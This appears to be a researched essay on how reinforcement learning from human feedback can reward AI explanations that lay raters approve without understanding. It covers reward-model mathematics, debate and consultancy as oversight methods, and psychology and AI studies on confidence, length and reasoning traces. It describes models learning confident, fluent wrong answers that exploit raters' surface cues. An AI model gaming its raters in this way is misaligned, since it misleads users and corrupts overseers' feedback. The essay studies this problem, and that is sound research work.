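# When human raters approve AI explanations they do not understand

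## How ratings train a model, and what approving without understanding means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its answers. Raters read several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training makes the system more likely to give answers of that kind. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, and it remains a standard part of turning a raw language model into an assistant. How well it works depends on how well raters can tell better answers from worse ones. When an answer explains a point of law, a proof or a diagnosis, many raters cannot tell, but they still have to give a rating.

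Suppose a rater with no legal training must rate an AI system's answer to this question. A tenant in Indiana falls on a staircase and sues the landlord, who put up a handrail a week after the fall. At trial, the landlord claims that the staircase belongs to the shop next door and that he has no control over it. Can the tenant's lawyer tell the jury about the handrail? The AI system answers no. It cites Rule 407 and explains that a plaintiff may not use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. It notes that the handrail went up a week after the fall and concludes, without hedging, that the judge must keep the evidence out.

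That answer is wrong. Rule 407 of the Indiana Rules of Evidence, *Subsequent Remedial Measures*, bars evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. But the court may admit the same evidence for another purpose, such as proving control, if the parties dispute it. If a landlord denies that a staircase is his but later installs a handrail on it, the tenant has fairly good evidence that he controls it. The explanation contained no false statement until its conclusion, so the rater would have to know about this exception to catch the error.

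If the landlord instead admits that the staircase is his and denies only that he was careless, the same explanation leads to the right result, at least if the lawyer has no other use for the evidence. The rater's experience of reading it is the same in both versions, and her rating presumably is too.

Questions like this one are realistic test material. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) put evidence-law questions to mostly lay judges, an experiment discussed again under confirmation bias. Lawyers can struggle with the rule too. McQuillan notes in *Limiting Limited Liability* (2023) that the text of the federal version does not define which measures it covers, and that courts have read it differently. The staircase is an easier case because the text answers the question.

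### From a preference to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers begin with a language model trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Such a model often continues a question with more text instead of answering it, so they train it on examples of questions with good answers until it responds in that format.

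Then they collect preferences and build a reward model. For each prompt the language model generates two or more answers, and a rater picks the better one. In the jargon, the winner is the "chosen" answer and the loser the "rejected" one. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but they usually reduce this to a plain verdict before training. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so that its output is a single number, a score for the answer, instead of more text. Developers fit the scores to the verdicts with a formula that goes back to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952 on paired comparisons:

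P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt. P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The reward model's scores for the two answers are r(A) and r(B), and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A scores one point more than B, it is about 73%, and if A scores three points more, it is about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change any probability.

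Fitting means adjusting the reward model so that it gives high probabilities to the choices raters made in the recorded pairs. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. This penalty is about 0.1 for a choice given 90% and about 2.3 for a choice given 10%, so the choices to which the model gave low probabilities change it most.

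The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer the gap in scores from raters' choices. Suppose raters compare a confident answer with a hesitant one that is equally good, and pick the confident one 80% of the time. The gap that best fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.4 points in favour of confidence. Confidence can gain this advantage without anyone intending it. The formula has no term for correctness. Its inputs are the texts and the verdicts, so correctness affects the scores only as far as it affected the verdicts. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, since it is only the best of the answers shown, and all of them may be wrong.

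In the staircase case, the rater might see the confident wrong answer next to a more hesitant one, in which the judge may admit the handrail as evidence of who controlled the stairs. If she picks the confident answer, the pair goes into the dataset with the wrong answer marked as chosen, and it looks just like a pair that a law professor judged.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model now scores answers in place of the raters, so whatever they favoured, for good or bad reasons, affects the scores of answers that none of them has seen. Because the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, optimising too hard for its scores produces answers that score well but are not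 good. Lambert calls this over-optimisation, and developers limit it partly with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

Raters had an easier task in an early version of the method. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. People could also mark the two clips as equally good or as incomparable, and the researchers left incomparable pairs out of the database. Someone watching a clip from a video game can usually see what is going on in it. Lambert says one of the core intuitions behind preference data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That seems right for a poem or a polite email, but the rater with the staircase question can neither write a good answer nor tell it from a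 bad one.

RLHF is no longer the only training after the first, text-predicting stage. Developers now do a good deal of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking the result, such as by comparing the answer to a maths problem with a known solution. They also use preferences from other AI models, though according to Lambert, how the leading developers balance human and AI preferences is not public. The worry about raters therefore applies most where no automatic check exists and the reward depends on somebody's opinion of the answer.

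### Methods for supervising what one cannot check

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe the underlying problem as giving accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time.

The best-known proposal is debate. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that an opponent will point out a flaw the judge would have missed. In the staircase case, the opponent would quote the rest of Rule 407.

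Researchers test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for an answer the experimenter has assigned, which is wrong in half the cases. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, and this version is much harder for debate to beat. A judge who always agrees with the adviser is right 50% of the time in ordinary consultancy, but as often as the adviser is in open consultancy. If the adviser is a strong model, this judge gets a high score without any effort, and Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight method should have to beat that score.

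They trace the term to a 2024 proposal by Roger, whose version also used the judge's estimate of how likely the adviser is to be right as the adviser's training reward. In that form, open consultancy closely resembles RLHF on explanations. A model chooses an answer, justifies it, and receives more reward the more the reader believes it.

All of these methods still depend on people. Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show to argue that a system trained by debate is safe. One of their key assumptions is good human input, meaning that human judgements, or simulations of them, reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that reach the judges. Debate can shrink the question a person has to settle, but if people cannot settle the smaller question either, the training signal is still bad.

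### Correct, followed, approved

It helps to separate three questions about the rater and the handrail: whether the answer is correct, whether she can follow the explanation well enough that she would have been able to notice a wrong step, and whether she approves the explanation.

Approval without understanding means that a rater approves an explanation she could not have followed or checked, whether or not the answer is correct. Both versions of the staircase case therefore count, including the one in which the system is right. Even if her approval turns out to be right, by luck or because the system is usually right, she has not checked the explanation.

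Her understanding has to be judged by whether she could have noticed an error, because feeling that she follows the explanation is a poor guide. The explanation is clearly written, and its conclusion seems to follow from the rule and the fact it gives. But she doesn't know that the rule has exceptions, and nothing in the text would lead her to suspect it. Understanding also comes in degrees, so she might be able to check the dates but not the law.

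An experienced lawyer who skims the same answer and misses the dispute over control has also approved an error, but hers is an ordinary mistake that more time or a second look would probably fix. More time with the same text would do little to help the lay rater. If the lay rater had rejected the answer because its tone annoyed her, she would have rejected it without understanding it, and her rejection would be no more useful for determining whether the answer is correct.

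Several neighbouring problems get mixed up with this one.

Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling people what they already believe, and the rater has no beliefs about Rule 407 for the model to flatter. The remedies also differ. Lambert reports a question, inspired by the reinforcement-learning researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. Splitting the two jobs might well reduce sycophancy, since the writer's opinions tend to show in the prompt and a different rater has less reason to want them confirmed. But the split would not help a rater who does not know the law.

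Raters also make random errors, such as clicking the wrong button when they are tired. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* already allowed for this by including a constant chance of error in its model of the human rater, however large the difference between the two clips. These errors weaken the training signal without biasing it. If a rater who knows the law perfectly slips on one answer in ten, she still approves 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, and with enough ratings the slips average out. More ratings don't correct errors caused by the text itself, because a crisp, confident explanation that persuades one lay rater will tend to persuade the next. The extra ratings only strengthen the reward model's tendency to score crisp explanations highly.

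The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, treats this as a research problem in its own right. *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, covers the problem under the heading "systematic human error" and lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flaws in reasoning among the causes. In the setting it describes, as in the staircase case, someone could in principle know how good the answers are, but the model has more expertise than the people who rate it.

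Deference is the hardest to distinguish from approval without understanding, because it often leads to such approval. People defer when they accept an answer because they believe its source is reliable, as they do with doctors, encyclopaedias and bus timetables, and mostly they are right to. A rater who thinks "I can't follow this, but the system is usually right" has an accurate view of her own position, but the rating form does not record that thought. Her approval enters the dataset as a judgement about this particular answer, although she judged only its source.

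### Two raters with the same score

A small calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and two people rate the same 400 answers, 300 correct and 100 incorrect. The blanket approver approves every answer. The selective rater, who knows something about the subject but is not an expert, approves 75% of the correct answers and 25% of the incorrect ones.

| | Blanket approver | Selective rater |
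|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (of 300) | 300 | 225 |
| Incorrect answers approved (of 100) | 100 | 25 |
| Verdicts that agree with the truth (of 400) | 300 | 300 |
| Agreement with the truth | 75% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 100% | 25% |
| Discrimination | 0 points | 50 points |

The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that a rater approves. Discrimination is the approval rate for correct answers minus the approval rate for incorrect ones. An experimenter who reported only how often each rater agreed with the truth would conclude that the two raters are equally good, because both score 75%. The blanket approver scores 75% because she approves everything and 75% of the model's answers are correct. The selective rater reaches the same score by partly sorting correct answers from incorrect ones, though she rejects 75 correct answers in the process. Of the answers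 she approves, 90% are correct.

The tenant has no lawyer and must decide today whether to bring up the handrail. If his own guess would be a coin toss, accepting the system's answer raises his chance of being right from 50% to 75%, so deferring is a good policy for him as a user. Deferring can even make a person and a model together look better than either alone, without any skill at spotting the model's errors. Someone who answers the questions she knows and defers on the rest may beat both her own unaided score and the model's. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy explains part of an earlier, more hopeful result on AI-assisted question answering.

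To remove wrong answers, training needs ratings that help distinguish them from correct ones. If a share *a* of a model's answers is correct, the share a rater approves is her false-positive rate plus her discrimination times *a*. For the selective rater, that is 0.25 + 0.5*a*, so a model that improves from 75% to 85% correct gets five more approvals per hundred answers. The blanket approver would approve every answer even if the model were always wrong. Her ratings fairly reflect what she believes about the system, but they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

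The same holds when raters compare pairs of answers. Suppose each rater sees one correct and one incorrect answer, judges each separately, picks the one she approves, and tosses a coin if she approves both or neither. Her chance of picking the correct answer is one half plus half her discrimination. For the selective rater, that chance is 75%, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a lead of about 1.1 points for the correct answer. For the blanket approver, it is 50%, so the lead is zero.

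Deference carries information when raters compare different sources, because a sensible person defers more to good sources than to bad ones. But the two answers in a pair usually share a source, because developers prefer to collect ratings on answers from the model they are training or its close relatives. Any reputation the system has then applies equally to both answers, so it gives raters no reason to prefer one over the other.

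A rater who chose between each pair of answers by flipping a fair coin would waste the developer's money but do little other damage. Real raters are unlikely to be so neutral. They have to choose between two texts that differ in tone, length and vocabulary, and differences like these can sway them. If the features they favor are more common in correct answers, discrimination is above zero and the raters help without knowing how. Discrimination falls below zero if those features are more common in incorrect answers. For example, a rater who approves 60% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones has a discrimination of minus 10 points, and a model can then earn more approval from her by being wrong more often.

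### The argument

The case for concern fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. Raters who cannot follow an explanation judge it by surface cues, that is, by features such as confidence, fluency, length or jargon that a person can assess without following the reasoning. This would be false if such raters mostly guessed, deferred to everything alike, or found some indirect check, for instance by questioning the system until it contradicted itself.

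2. Surface cues can come apart from correctness. The cues need not be worthless for this to hold. UK AISI points out that people who are not experts can judge how far to trust an expert from tone, confidence and crispness, and lists it as an open question whether AI systems give off similar signals. It is enough that a model can acquire the tone without the knowledge behind it.

3. Training strengthens whatever raters reward. The reward model gives points to any feature that predicts their choices, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common. How far this goes in practice depends on what else is in the mix, such as ratings from experts, rewards that a program can verify, and the penalty for straying from the starting model.

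Conclusion: training on the ratings of people who cannot follow the explanations can produce errors that convince them.

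## Confidence, fluency and length as stand-ins for understanding

Psychologists studied how people respond to reasons that explain nothing long before anyone trained a chatbot on ratings. In the best-known experiment, published in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached people about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason (the experimenter was in a rush) or an empty one (the experimenter had to make copies). For a small request, the empty reason worked about as well as the real one, and both worked much better than no reason. When the experimenter had a lot to copy, the empty reason worked no better than none.

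In the photocopier experiment, people did weigh the reason for a request once agreeing to it inconvenienced them. Folkes partly replicated the experiment in 1985 and found that the kind of reason mattered even for small requests, which makes it hard to argue that people weren't listening. A rater usually loses nothing by approving a bad explanation, so her position is closer to that of someone facing a small request. But people at the photocopier were only deciding whether to do a stranger a favor, and didn't have to judge whether the reason was true.

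*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment closer to a rating task. Participants read descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good explanation or a bad one that mostly restated the finding. Some explanations also included a logically irrelevant remark about the brain. Readers at every level of expertise preferred good explanations to bad ones. But lay readers and students taking a neuroscience course were more satisfied when an explanation mentioned the brain, and the increase was largest for bad explanations. The remark did not increase neuroscience experts' satisfaction, and it made them like good explanations less.

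A remark about the brain also makes an explanation longer, so length might have caused the effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins separated the two in 2015 and found that each independently raised satisfaction. A plain reference to the brain worked as well as jargon. When asked to choose between a good and a bad explanation, people usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. Raters in RLHF also choose between two texts, so this is probably the most relevant of the older results.

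In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Eriksson asked people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research abstracts, some of which had an added sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. The added sentence made no sense in context, so nobody can have approved of it because they understood it. People with a background in the humanities or social sciences tended to rate an abstract higher when it included the equation, while people trained in mathematics, science or technology did not. These results come from a single online experiment.

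Irrelevant details can distort judgement even when they are true. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) asked participants to work out which of two states of the world held, and told them how likely each signal was in each state. Some signals were equally likely in both, so they should have changed nobody's mind. Participants often revised their beliefs as if the two states were equally likely. They did so most often when the signals were clues in a story, less often in an abstract puzzle about urns, and almost never when the researchers replaced the clues with an explicit message that there was no information. The shift was towards uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show that padding makes people more confident. But a few true, irrelevant facts might still weaken a rater's correct suspicion that an answer is wrong.

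*The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002) partly explains why readers fail to notice how little they have understood. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, then to write a step-by-step explanation and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of films. Later researchers found a similar drop when they asked people to explain how government policies would work. These experiments concern people's own knowledge, so applying them to somebody else's explanation requires an extra inference. It seems reasonable, because the lay rater who reads about the handrail never has to explain Rule 407 herself and so has little chance to find out that she can't.

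### When obscurity helps and when it hurts

These experiments might suggest that a writer gains approval by being hard to understand. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued for one version of this in *The Guru Effect* (2010). In his account, readers who trust an author assume that an obscure passage is worth the effort of interpreting. If they can't make sense of it, they conclude that the thought must be deep, because otherwise the author they admire would be talking nonsense. Admirers who discuss the passage then strengthen one another's belief. Sperber bases this on an argument about how interpretation works and reports no experiment to support it.

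Oppenheimer did run experiments, and most of the results count against Sperber. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), he replaced words in essays with needlessly long synonyms and asked readers about the author. The more complicated the essay, the less intelligent they thought its author was, whether the essay was good or bad. A more difficult translation of Descartes also lowered readers' opinion of the author, whether or not they knew he was Descartes and so had reason to expect good writing. But reading a paragraph of Descartes for an experiment is a poor test of how people judge a guru after years of devotion.

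In one of his later experiments, Oppenheimer gave some readers a page from a printer that was obviously low on toner. They could see why it was hard to read, and they overcorrected, rating the author as more intelligent than readers of a clean copy did. A lay rater who struggles with a legal explanation can likewise attribute the difficulty to not being a lawyer. If she overcorrects in the same way, she will rate the answer more highly because it is hard to follow, though an experiment on faint print is only weak evidence that she would.

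The experiments also created different kinds of difficulty. Oppenheimer's readers had to struggle through every line, while Weisberg's could take in a remark about the brain without slowing down and Eriksson's could skip the equation. One possible explanation for the differing results is that tiring prose loses approval, while content that is easy to read but hard to evaluate gains it from readers who lack the expertise to see that it adds nothing. Prestige and a ready excuse for the difficulty would then reduce the approval a tiring text loses.

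If that is right, needless obscurity is a poor way to win raters' approval. Language models rarely need it anyway, because they write clear sentences about subjects their readers don't know. The explanation of Rule 407, for example, contains no difficult words.

These experiments also measured different outcomes. Langer measured compliance, Weisberg satisfaction, Eriksson the perceived quality of research, and Oppenheimer mainly the perceived intelligence of an author. A result for one outcome may not hold for another, since a reader can find an author pompous and still believe what the author wrote.

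### Confidence and length in AI answers

Two papers from 2024 studied this question in AI systems. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo prompted models to write more or less assertively and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors crowd workers thought an answer contained. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined the preference data used to train reward models and found that raters tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty. Raters are sometimes right to do so, since a hedged answer to an easy question is worse. It is harder to determine how confidence affects a rater's judgement when everything else stays the same.

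Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied confidence and length separately in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read a question with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions came from a collection of multiple-choice exams and a trivia collection. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer systems have since overtaken.

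In the main experiment, 179 participants saw model answers worded as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one, or only the statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34, while the statements of confidence alone had about nine.

Participants believed confident answers more than hesitant ones, for every model and both kinds of question. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short explanations more than bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference, and they count anything above 10 as strong evidence. The factor was 25 for long over short explanations and above 100 for each of the other comparisons.

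Long explanations, with a hundred extra words, made participants more confident but no better at telling which answers were right. The researchers measured this ability by how often a participant gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for always ranking correct answers higher. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that there is no real difference.

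The same measure helps support the second premise, that surface cues do not always track correctness. In another experiment, participants read explanations that the models produced without instructions about tone or length. The participants' AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, reached 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

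The gap is large in reward-model terms. If a rater compares a correct and an incorrect answer and always picks the one she is more confident about, an AUC of 0.59 means she would pick the correct one 59% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that to a reward lead of about 0.4 points for the correct answer. Using the models' internal probabilities instead would give a lead of at least 1.1 points. The conversion is rough because Steyvers and colleagues compared answers to different questions, while raters in RLHF compare answers to the same question.

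Confident wording can also be a good cue when it matches the model's internal confidence. In a further analysis, the researchers kept only the responses where it did, so that "I am sure" went with answers the model was likely to get right. Participants then distinguished correct from incorrect answers better for all three models. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a person which of the others is right.

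### Explanations compared with bare answers

Before asking how an explanation's tone or length affects approval, one can ask whether including an explanation raises approval at all. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) reported a preregistered experiment in which 308 people saw difficult factual questions with responses from a fictional AI system called Theta. The responses varied in whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included clickable sources.

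Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants who saw an explanation, sources or both were also more confident in their own final answer and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Less interest in follow-up questions could matter for oversight, because they are one of the few ways someone who doesn't know the subject can check an answer.

Sources had a better effect than explanations. They increased reliance on correct answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. That counts against a strong version of the first premise, since someone who can't judge the law can still notice that two paragraphs contradict each other. This check on the content is limited, because an explanation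 can be consistent and wrong, as in the staircase case. Kim and colleagues also used naturally occurring contradictions, so those explanations may have been worse in other ways.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on different kinds of explanation. The researchers wanted to study people who know enough to engage with an explanation but not enough to solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them correct, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each right judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random from the wider collection.

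The researchers randomly assigned 25 participants to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, which is the text a reasoning model generates before it answers. A third saw another model's summary of the trace, since commercial chatbots often show summaries instead of raw traces. A fourth read an explanation of why the answer was correct, which a separate model wrote afterwards without being told whether the answer was correct. The last group read arguments both for and against the answer.

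| What participants saw | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved | Discrimination | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 40.9% |

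Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive without being informative, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The discrimination column, which is derived from the two columns before it, is as high for traces as for two-sided arguments, and higher with every kind of explanation than with none. People who read a trace approved about 15 points more of the correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the incorrect ones. Only the one-sided argument raised the false-positive rate, by about four points.

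The paper also says that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of approved answers that were wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The researchers attribute this to those participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the result still contradicts their claim.

The finding that people approved too many answers does hold up. Half of the answers were correct, but participants approved 66% of all answers after reading a one-sided argument, 64.5% after reading a trace, and 57.3% when they saw only the answer. With two-sided arguments, the approval rate was also 57.3%, and the false-positive rate was the lowest of any format. Two-sided arguments are therefore the best format if approving an incorrect answer is the worst mistake a rater can make.

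All of these comparisons are uncertain. Each approval rate is based on roughly 100 judgements, so chance alone could easily shift it by five points, and judgements by the same person are not independent. Even the 11-point gap between the highest and lowest false-positive rates could plausibly be due to chance. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

Before each answer, participants had also said whether they could solve the problem. Among those who said they couldn't, 46.7% of judgements were right when they saw only the answer, and 58.9% when they also saw a trace. A person who can't solve a problem may still learn something from a raw trace, which includes the model's hesitations and false starts. A reader with school mathematics might notice when it keeps changing course. With the one-sided argument, which has no such signs of trouble, only 51.2% of judgements were right.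 These subgroups are smaller still, but the pattern suggests that a polished explanation can remove cues that would have helped.

### Experts judging without an answer key

The participants in these experiments were mostly laypeople answering questions with known answers. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied people doing something closer to their normal work. They had 72 experts and 156 community screeners judge 48 submissions to a global health challenge at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each submission, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

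Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission. Adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow it on subjective criteria, but made no significant difference on objective ones. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts, unlike in Weisberg's and Eriksson's experiments, where expertise protected people. But Lane and colleagues counted screeners as experts if they were affiliated with MIT Solve, and on subjective criteria even a real expert has no rule to check the rationale against.

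The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. When the AI system recommended failing a submission on objective grounds, screeners who engaged more with the recommendation overrode it more often, especially if it came with a rationale. This may be because people who already doubted a recommendation clicked more. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a rationale gives people something to check against the facts when the grounds are objective.

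*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference version of the work, analysed 3,002 screening decisions and found that people made better decisions with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. Adding rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions further. Screeners were more likely to follow a recommendation when its narrative was persuasive and consistent across criteria. The researchers think the screeners were using coherence as a shortcut.

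A newer version appears to report worse results for the narrative rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions and recommendations with narratives did not. She also reports that screeners with narratives turned down more proposals that an independent panel of experts wanted to advance. The versions therefore differ on whether the narratives added nothing or cancelled the benefit of the recommendations. The standard of correctness is also less firm than in an exam, because it is the panel's opinion.

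### Whether the raters understood

Raters who learn from a good explanation why an answer is correct should approve it more often, so a higher approval rate is not by itself evidence of a failure. A rise in approval of incorrect answers is more suspicious, but to show that raters approved answers without understanding them, researchers would also have to measure whether the raters could have noticed the errors, and few do.

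Eriksson's design avoids the problem by using a sentence that nobody could understand in its context. Steyvers and colleagues have indirect evidence from multiple-choice experiments in which participants gave their own answer after reading the model's. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. People who understood the explanations well enough to find the errors should have done better.

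Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. For helpful and unhelpful explanations separately, they report the approval rate, the share of approvals that were wrong and the share of judgements that were right. These figures can be used to calculate how many of the answers were correct. About 52% of answers were correct when participants called the summary helpful, and about 47% when they called it unhelpful. Yet participants approved 77% of the answers in the first group and 25% in the second. Self-reported understanding was therefore associated with a much higher approval rate, although the answers were only slightly more likely to be correct.

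For full traces, participants' feeling that the explanation helped was a slightly better guide to whether the answer was correct. When they called the trace helpful, about 55% of the answers were correct and they approved 87%, compared with about 44% and 36% when they didn't. Participants found raw traces helpful least often, in 56.5% of cases, and one-sided arguments most often, in 83%, although those arguments came from a separate model and could not describe how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer.

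We can't tell from the calculation whether participants formed their opinion of the explanation before or after they judged the answer. They judged the answer before they rated the explanation, so some may have rejected an answer for other reasons and then called its explanation unhelpful. Someone who feels that she understood an explanation may also have actually understood it.

A direct test would be closer to what Rozenblit and Keil did and easy to add to a rating task. After a rater approves the explanation about the handrail, a researcher could ask her whether the answer would change if the landlord had admitted that the staircase was his. A rater who understands the rule would say yes and could explain why. The lay rater would probably say that the judge must exclude the evidence either way.

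## Agreeing because agreement seems expected

A rater who can't answer a follow-up question about the handrail may know she doesn't understand the explanation and approve it anyway. She has to give a verdict, the explanation is probably right, and saying yes takes less effort than working out what she is missing. Acquiescence means agreeing because agreement is expected or easier, without being persuaded. On the rating form, it looks the same as falling for a confident tone or trusting a system that is usually right.

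### Forms of acquiescence

In the simplest form, which survey researchers call yes-saying, some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. To detect it, researchers give a statement to one random group and its opposite to another. In an example from Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), about 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of another group agreed with the reverse. The two shares total about 117%, so roughly one person in six must have been ready to agree with either statement.

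Yes-saying might also explain why participants in Palod and colleagues' study approved too many answers even when they saw no explanation. But people who believe AI systems are usually right would do the same. Asking half of the participants whether an answer is correct, and the other half whether it contains an error, would help distinguish the two causes.

Solomon Asch studied conformity, or going along with a group, in experiments in the 1950s. His subjects said which of three lines matched a reference line after hearing several actors, posing as fellow participants, give the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 subjects gave wrong answers in 36.8% of the trials in which the actors did. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 participants in all and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when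 correct answers earned money.

Most answers were still correct, and *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticises the usual accounts of Asch for playing this down. It also points out that some participants may have treated the group's answers as information about the lines. The error rate counts both participants who deferred to the group because its disagreement made them doubt their eyes and those who acquiesced, repeating the group's answer while still trusting their eyes.

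Apparent authority can have a similar effect. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Hofling, Brotzman and colleagues had a stranger phone hospital nurses, claim to be a doctor and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 were about to give it when an observer stopped them. In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), Rank and Jacobson used a familiar drug and let the nurses consult colleagues, and 16 of 18 refused. A lay rater reading about Rule 407 is more like the nurses in the first study, because she doesn't know the subject and usually has nobody to ask.

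People also pretend to understand so as not to look ignorant. Miller and McFarland (2024), in *When Social Comparison Goes Awry*, describe a professor who pauses in a difficult lecture to ask for questions. The students are confused, but none raises a hand for fear of embarrassment. Each then mistakes the others' silence for understanding. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* argues that this fear of social consequences is essential to such cases, and that a student who knows why he himself is silent should be slower to draw conclusions from the others' silence. A developer who receives thousands of raters' verdicts and no admissions of confusion is in a similar position to the professor.

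Something similar happens in opinion polls. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research in which people without a real opinion give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid appearing ignorant. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question again months later.

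### A rater alone at a screen

Nobody watches the rater as she reads, and no colleague answers aloud before her. That probably weakens the pressure to agree, but other people's opinions can affect someone who never meets them. Franzen and Mader's review covers several experiments in which people conformed even though their answers were anonymous. In one, Crutchfield found that 58% of people under group pressure agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of people who answered alone. The groups had only 50 and 40 people.

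The effect on training depends on whether the rater judges answers singly or compares them. Suppose the selective rater from the earlier calculation, who approves 75% of correct answers and 25% of incorrect ones, says yes without thinking one time in five. She now approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, so her discrimination falls from 50 points to 40. This makes her ratings less informative, but it can't push her discrimination below zero. When she compares two answers, she can't choose between them by saying yes to both, so she has to decide some other way. Acquiescence can favour wrong answers only if raters are more inclined to agree with them, for example because a wrong answer is worded so that questioning it would seem foolish.

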